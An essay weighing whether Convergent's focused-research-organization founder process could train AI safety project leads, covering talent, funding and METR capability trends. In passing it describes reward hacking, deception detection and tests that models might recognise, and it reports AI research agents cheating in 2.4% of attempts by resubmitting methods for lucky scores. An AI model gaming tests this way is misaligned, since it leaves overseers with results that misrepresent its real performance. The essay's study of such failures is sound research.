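Convergent's process has produced leaders for projects that end in a tool or a dataset, and some AI safety projects are of this kind. A directed safety project has a defined deliverable and a team working to a common plan. Its project lead is responsible for the plan, the people, the money and the result. The argument for preparing project leads in the way Convergent prepares founders has five premises:

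1. AI safety is short of people who can lead projects.
2. Some safety problems are FRO-shaped.
3. Suitable specialists exist, and enough of them would take the job despite what AI companies pay.
4. Funders will commit about $10 million or more to a plan and a person.
5. A lead can be ready in time to matter.

If the first premise is false, the process might still work but would add little, because someone would have led the projects anyway. If any of the others is false, most of the process fails, though some parts could still be useful.

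### Premise 1: AI safety is short of project leads

Most of the evidence is about senior staff in general. In late 2025, MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that safety organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hired very selectively, which kept promising people out of the field. It added that AI was making this worse by raising the standard a new researcher has to meet to be useful.

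Job advertisements are consistent with this. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs on June 17 at eight safety organizations, excluding the leading AI companies. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers.

In interviews from 2024, MATS found that organizations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted people to run experiments, while those with 10–30 staff most wanted "amplifiers", roughly meaning researchers whose main strength is managing people and projects. FROs also usually have 10–30 staff, so a safety FRO would need the same kind of person that other organizations of that size were already competing for.

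None of this evidence measures how many project leads are missing. Someone who can supervise two junior researchers can't necessarily run an organization of 20, and an organization may advertise senior research posts even when it has all the managers it needs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the material available in late April 2026, concludes that the field "probably" needs more leaders but warns that many of the sources are outdated or unreliable.

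However, interviews with hiring managers could easily miss a shortage of project leads, because a project that never started has no hiring manager to interview. Funders would know about some of these projects. Miyazono reports that many grantmakers complain of too few capable organizations, though he runs a nonprofit that exists to solve this problem. A funder could help settle the question by publishing how many projects it wanted to support last year but couldn't because nobody suitable would lead them. The shortage of experienced researchers is fairly well supported, but without such a count, the shortage of project leads is only plausible.

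### Premise 2: Some safety problems are FRO-shaped

Marblestone and Gamick wrote in 2025 that Convergent was looking into what FROs could do about cybersecurity and controlling AI systems. Some of the clearest examples involve hardware. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, covered changes to AI chips or their software that make it easier to verify how people use the chips. For instance, a chip that could reliably prove its location would help a government enforce export controls. Proposals could include designs, prototypes and secure enclosures, which one team can build and another can try to break.

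Many other safety problems are much less like this. Two cases show the difference.

#### Tools for formal specifications

Miyazono's planned FRO for specification tools meets most of Convergent's conditions. As AI systems write more code, more engineers need to know whether the code does what they intended. The tools could be free software, and people who already use proof assistants such as Lean would be natural first users. Experts in programming languages, verification and interface design would have to work together for several years, and much of their work would be too routine to publish.

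The team could also define success in advance. For example, it might give engineers 100 specifications containing deliberate mistakes and measure how many more they find with the tool than without it. A donor could understand that test, and a chief executive could plan toward it.

The condition about existing institutions is the doubtful one. Theorem Labs, the start-up that grew out of Atlas's research, already works in this area, and AI companies could build specification tools into their coding products. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on AI and security includes formal verification of critical infrastructure, so smaller teams can apply for money for parts of the work. The best argument for an FRO is probably that a company has good reason to make tools that work best with its own AI model, but an engineer may want to check one company's code with tools that don't depend on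 that company. Miyazono would still have to show that a start-up couldn't make money from neutral tools.

Even excellent specification tools would address only part of AI safety. An engineer can specify that a program must never send certain files outside a network, but nobody knows how to specify "this model does not deceive its users" as exactly. The project would mostly protect the software around AI systems, which is valuable but much narrower than making the systems themselves trustworthy.

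#### Why models acquire unwanted goals

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding some outputs over others. A model may learn to do whatever earns the reward, such as satisfying an automatic test, instead of what the developers wanted. If it pursued such a goal in new situations, it could cause unintended harm. Many safety researchers want to know when and why training produces unwanted goals.

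If a founder asked for $30 million over five years to find out what goals a model learns in training, it's unclear what the organization would deliver. Some researchers might want a theory that predicts which goals a given kind of training produces. Others might want a way to read a model's goals from its internal workings, or might doubt that "goal" is the right word for what the model has learned. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points to a related difficulty in detecting deception, which depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to a model.

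Their experiment also found little agreement about what to work on. They asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, then estimated how often two researchers would prefer the same one. Before any discussion, the figure was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Among preferences that researchers held strongly after discussing them in pairs, agreement was 68%. The proposals were for experiments, so researchers might agree even less about theoretical work.

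Disagreement about what to try would matter less if everyone could recognize success afterwards. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, argues that alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. The results can look convincing and still contain serious mistakes that nobody notices. An FRO's board would have this problem at every go/no-go point. If the team presented an elegant theory of unwanted goals after two years, the board might not be able to tell whether to continue.

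Someone who favours FROs could reply that the organization should build a tool for studying the question instead of trying to answer it, as E11 Bio does for brain science. One plausible candidate is a tool that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and automatically builds a realistic test for it. The test would have to provoke the behaviour reliably and be hard for the model to recognize as a test. A team could build this tool and measure how well it worked.

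But such a tool would only show when a model misbehaves, so other researchers would still have to explain why. Hiring them all into one organization would create the kind of open-ended institute that Convergent turns down. The premise is true of some tools, hardware and datasets that safety researchers need, but not of many of the questions they most want to answer.

### Premise 3: Suitable people exist and would move

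The first and third premises are in tension, because the scarcer experienced people are, the harder it is to recruit a lead without taking one from elsewhere. If a new project hires a senior researcher from a safety nonprofit, that nonprofit loses someone who was supervising juniors, and the field as a whole may gain nothing.

One answer is to recruit from outside AI safety, as Atlas wants to do with security specialists. A chip designer or the manager of a verification team might know more about a directed project's central problem than most safety researchers do. An operational co-founder might not need a background in AI. Ten projects need only ten leads and perhaps ten co-founders, so there could be enough candidates even if AI companies outbid nonprofits for most of them.

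There is little direct evidence that these people would come. Convergent's FROs already struggle to match technology companies' pay for some jobs, and those companies are the main rival employers in AI safety. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, planned in January 2026 to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, so it evidently expected to find people. But the plan doesn't show that it found them, and a research job is less demanding than starting an organization.

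Most founders of the American FROs were inventors continuing their own work with more people, which suggests looking for similar people in AI safety. One example would be an engineer whose checking tool has a few hundred users but whose employer won't pay for a full team. Such a person gives up less than someone who takes on a stranger's plan. If they built the tool at an AI company, though, they might need the company's permission to take the work with them.

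It is reasonable to hope that this premise is true, but there is little evidence for it yet. Atlas's recruitment should provide better evidence, particularly if Atlas publishes how many qualified people it approached, how many refused, and whether they refused because of the money.

### Premise 4: Funders will back a plan and a person

Safety funders can pay for something the size of an FRO. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $28,675,000 over three years to FAR.AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, a database copy of the grant notice. That is about $9.6 million a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists four other main supporters that year, but a single donor seems to have provided most of the money.

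However, FAR.AI had started in 2022 and already had a team, published research and a series of workshops. The grant also covered a wide range of work, including a larger research team, a governance team and a fellowship programme. So the grant is good evidence that a donor will commit this much to safety research, but weak evidence that one would commit it to a first-time leader with one deliverable.

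Open calls, which are easier for newcomers to enter, offer less money. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for better tests of AI capabilities was open to new organizations, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and reducing deception in AI models. Longview Philanthropy planned to distribute $2–10 million through its whole hardware call, so even a team that received all of it would have had at most half the minimum cost of a typical FRO.

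Government money might fill the gap, but so far governments have mostly had other aims. Marblestone and Gamick note that the White House's AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements with FROs to speed up AI innovation and science that uses AI. ARIA's award to Meridial is the kind of commitment this premise requires, but ARIA didn't fund the residency's AI hardware team.

A lead could try to combine smaller grants. A $1 million grant might pay for the riskiest technical work, a $5 million grant might pay for a small team and a prototype, and a larger donor could then take over. As with any small start, the lead would have to do more fundraising in the middle of the project and would have less security.

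So the premise holds for established organizations but is unproven for new ones. An organization that wants to copy Convergent should probably get a conditional commitment from one large funder before recruiting anyone, as Convergent did in Britain.

### Premise 5: A lead can be ready in time

The UK residency took just under 15 months from the first webinar to the launch of two FROs. That is quick for a new scientific institution, but AI may change a lot in 15 months.

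METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this change by giving models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held for the fifteen months between the opening of the call and the launch, time horizons would double about 4.2 times, and AI systems would be able to do software tasks about 18 times as long.

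| Period | Doublings | Growth if the trend held |
|---|---|---|
| Six months (the residency itself) | 1.7 | About 3-fold |
| 15 months (webinar to launch) | 4.2 | About 18-fold |
| Three years (a short FRO) | 10 | About 1,000-fold |
| Seven years (a long FRO) | 23.3 | About 10 million-fold |

In November 2026, the best public models could do tasks that take a person about 27 hours. Eighteen times that is about 480 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work. A specification tool that seemed to need several programmers when its founder applied might need only one, working with AI agents, by the time the money arrived. The seven-year figure would mean tasks that take a person more than 100,000 working years. That figure is no use for planning, and the trend will probably break long before then.

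#### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by 10% or more, and a 10% change would turn 18-fold growth over 15 months into 14-fold or 25-fold growth. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

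It is much less clear that the trend applies to an FRO's work. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result rather than scoring it by algorithm.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

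A gap of that size is only about five doublings, so the calculation is still useful. If horizons on real work were growing at the same rate, they would be 18 or 19 months behind the forecasts, and an 18-fold increase would still take 15 months. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026. If that continues, a project lead has more time than the table suggests. But four months at one company is limited evidence, so a sensible lead would prepare for both possibilities.

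#### Do adaptable goals solve the problem?

Convergent's practice of revising near-term goals while keeping a long-term aim works well when methods change. For example, if AI agents learn to write the code for a specification tool, the lead can hire fewer programmers and spend the savings on testing the tool with engineers.

Revising near-term goals doesn't help if the long-term aim becomes pointless. An AI company might release a free tool that does everything the FRO had promised for its fourth year. By then the FRO would have 20 employees and a donor who had paid for five years of work, and all of them would find it easier to adjust the goal than to close. It would make sense for a safety project to add regular go/no-go reviews based on AI progress. One rule could be to stop building any part that an outsider with ordinary AI agents could reproduce in a month. Someone who doesn't work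 at the FRO should run these reviews.

The choice of project also matters, because some deliverables should keep their value when AI improves quickly. A tamper-resistant enclosure for AI chips has to be manufactured and physically tested against attacks, and officials from rival countries have to decide whether they trust it. Better AI could speed up the design but would help less with the negotiations. A software-only tool is riskier, unless AI progress also increases the need for it. This may be the case for specification tools, because more AI-written code means more code that somebody has to check.

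A safety programme could also save time before the launch. In the calculation, the residency's six months of preparation account for about three-fold growth. The other nine months, spent mostly on choosing applicants, deciding on funding and setting up the organizations, account for nearly six-fold growth. A programme in a hurry should therefore probably shorten selection and funding decisions before it cuts the training. It could accept applications all year and ask its funder to decide within a month, which would bring the total to perhaps eight or nine months.

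This premise seems true if the lead can change the plan and the aim is likely to be worth pursuing for at least a few years, but not if the lead has to deliver in 2031 exactly what a proposal described in 2026.

### What changes when AI agents do part of the research

AI progress also affects how many leads the field needs and what they would do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and revealing private information. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, share the score with the other agents,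 and then try again.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But cheap repeated attempts are a real advantage, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

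At that price, $1 million buys 250,000 agent hours, equal to about 125 years of full-time work. An FRO with 20 staff does 100 person-years of work in five years. An hour of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's, but a lead with a measurable problem might now need only a handful of colleagues, while Convergent's founders needed 20. A team of five would need far less managing, which is the part of the job that scientists find hardest.

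People still had to decide what the agents would work on and how to score it. Chen and colleagues found that the improvements agents made by optimizing for a single test didn't carry over to other tests, so a varied set of tests was essential. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. A project lead would have to design the tests, arrange the monitoring, and notice when a rising score no longer reflected real improvement.

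#### Can AI systems choose the projects as well?

So far, AI systems are worse at choosing research than at carrying it out. Baig and colleagues built a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety proposals on which researchers had clear preferences. Almost all the models scored close to chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. When the two proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

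Studies outside safety research have found similar weaknesses. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers later published. The models found many of the same topics and methods but rarely the same concrete approach. Expert reviewers thought the AI proposals were furthest behind in their chance of success. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents each proposed five small experiments and chose one. They were worse at judging the experiments than at writing them, and the study found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the first one it thought of.

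METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task fairly close to a safety lead's work. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

For now, cheap AI research probably makes good project leads more valuable. If ten people can do what 50 did, the same donors can fund more projects, and each project still needs someone to choose the goal and decide whether the results are real. This may not last, because a person who starts preparing today might lead a project until 2032, and models could become better judges than most people well before then.

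Having a human lead also doesn't rule out the undetected mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues describe. If 200 agents produce a convincing but flawed argument that a model is safe, one person may be no better than the agents at finding the flaw. The lead would need independent reviewers, tests with known answers, and a willingness to report when nobody can tell whether the argument is right.

The FRO model works best when a team can define its deliverable and outsiders can check it, but such work is also the easiest to give to AI agents. The case for a large team of engineers is therefore weakening fastest in pure software, one of the areas best suited to FROs. The case for a large human team is stronger in projects that need hardware, human participants or agreement between governments.

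### What could be adopted separately

Several of Convergent's practices don't depend on a defined deliverable, so safety organizations could adopt them without setting up FROs.

Gap-mapping is the easiest part to copy. Researchers who study unwanted goals could hold a workshop on what slows them down. They might find that they all need the same collection of test models, or that they disagree about what would count as an answer. Either finding would be useful to a funder. However, a map of AI safety would need frequent revision.

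Paid time to plan also works for almost any project. At the minimum salary Atlas offers its founders, paying two people to plan for six months would cost $150,000. They might conclude that the project should be a start-up, or that it shouldn't exist. For someone with an open-ended question, the best use of the time may be to find out whether any part of the question can become a measurable project.

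An operational co-founder is useful to any group that has to hire people, pay them and report to donors. A theoretical research group with 15 members has to do all of these things, even if nobody can predict what it will discover.

Early contact with funders needs more care when research is open-ended. A donor to a directed project can say what evidence would persuade them to pay for the next stage, but in open-ended research the same conversation may push a scientist toward what the donor already believes. It would be safer to ask donors how much money is available, for how long and on what conditions, and to let the researchers choose the question.

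The other main parts of the process need a defined deliverable. Without one, there is nothing to test at a go/no-go point, and a team under pressure could pass it by redefining the question. A fixed end date would close a research group even if it was about to learn something. A donor would have no basis for deciding whether the work should cost $10 million or $50 million, and a chief executive wouldn't know which engineers to hire or who would take over the result.

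A group can move from one arrangement to the other, as Lean's developers did. Researchers studying unwanted goals could begin with a small grant, time to plan and a good operations manager. If they built an instrument that other laboratories kept asking to use, they would have a deliverable, and probably a project lead who already understood it.
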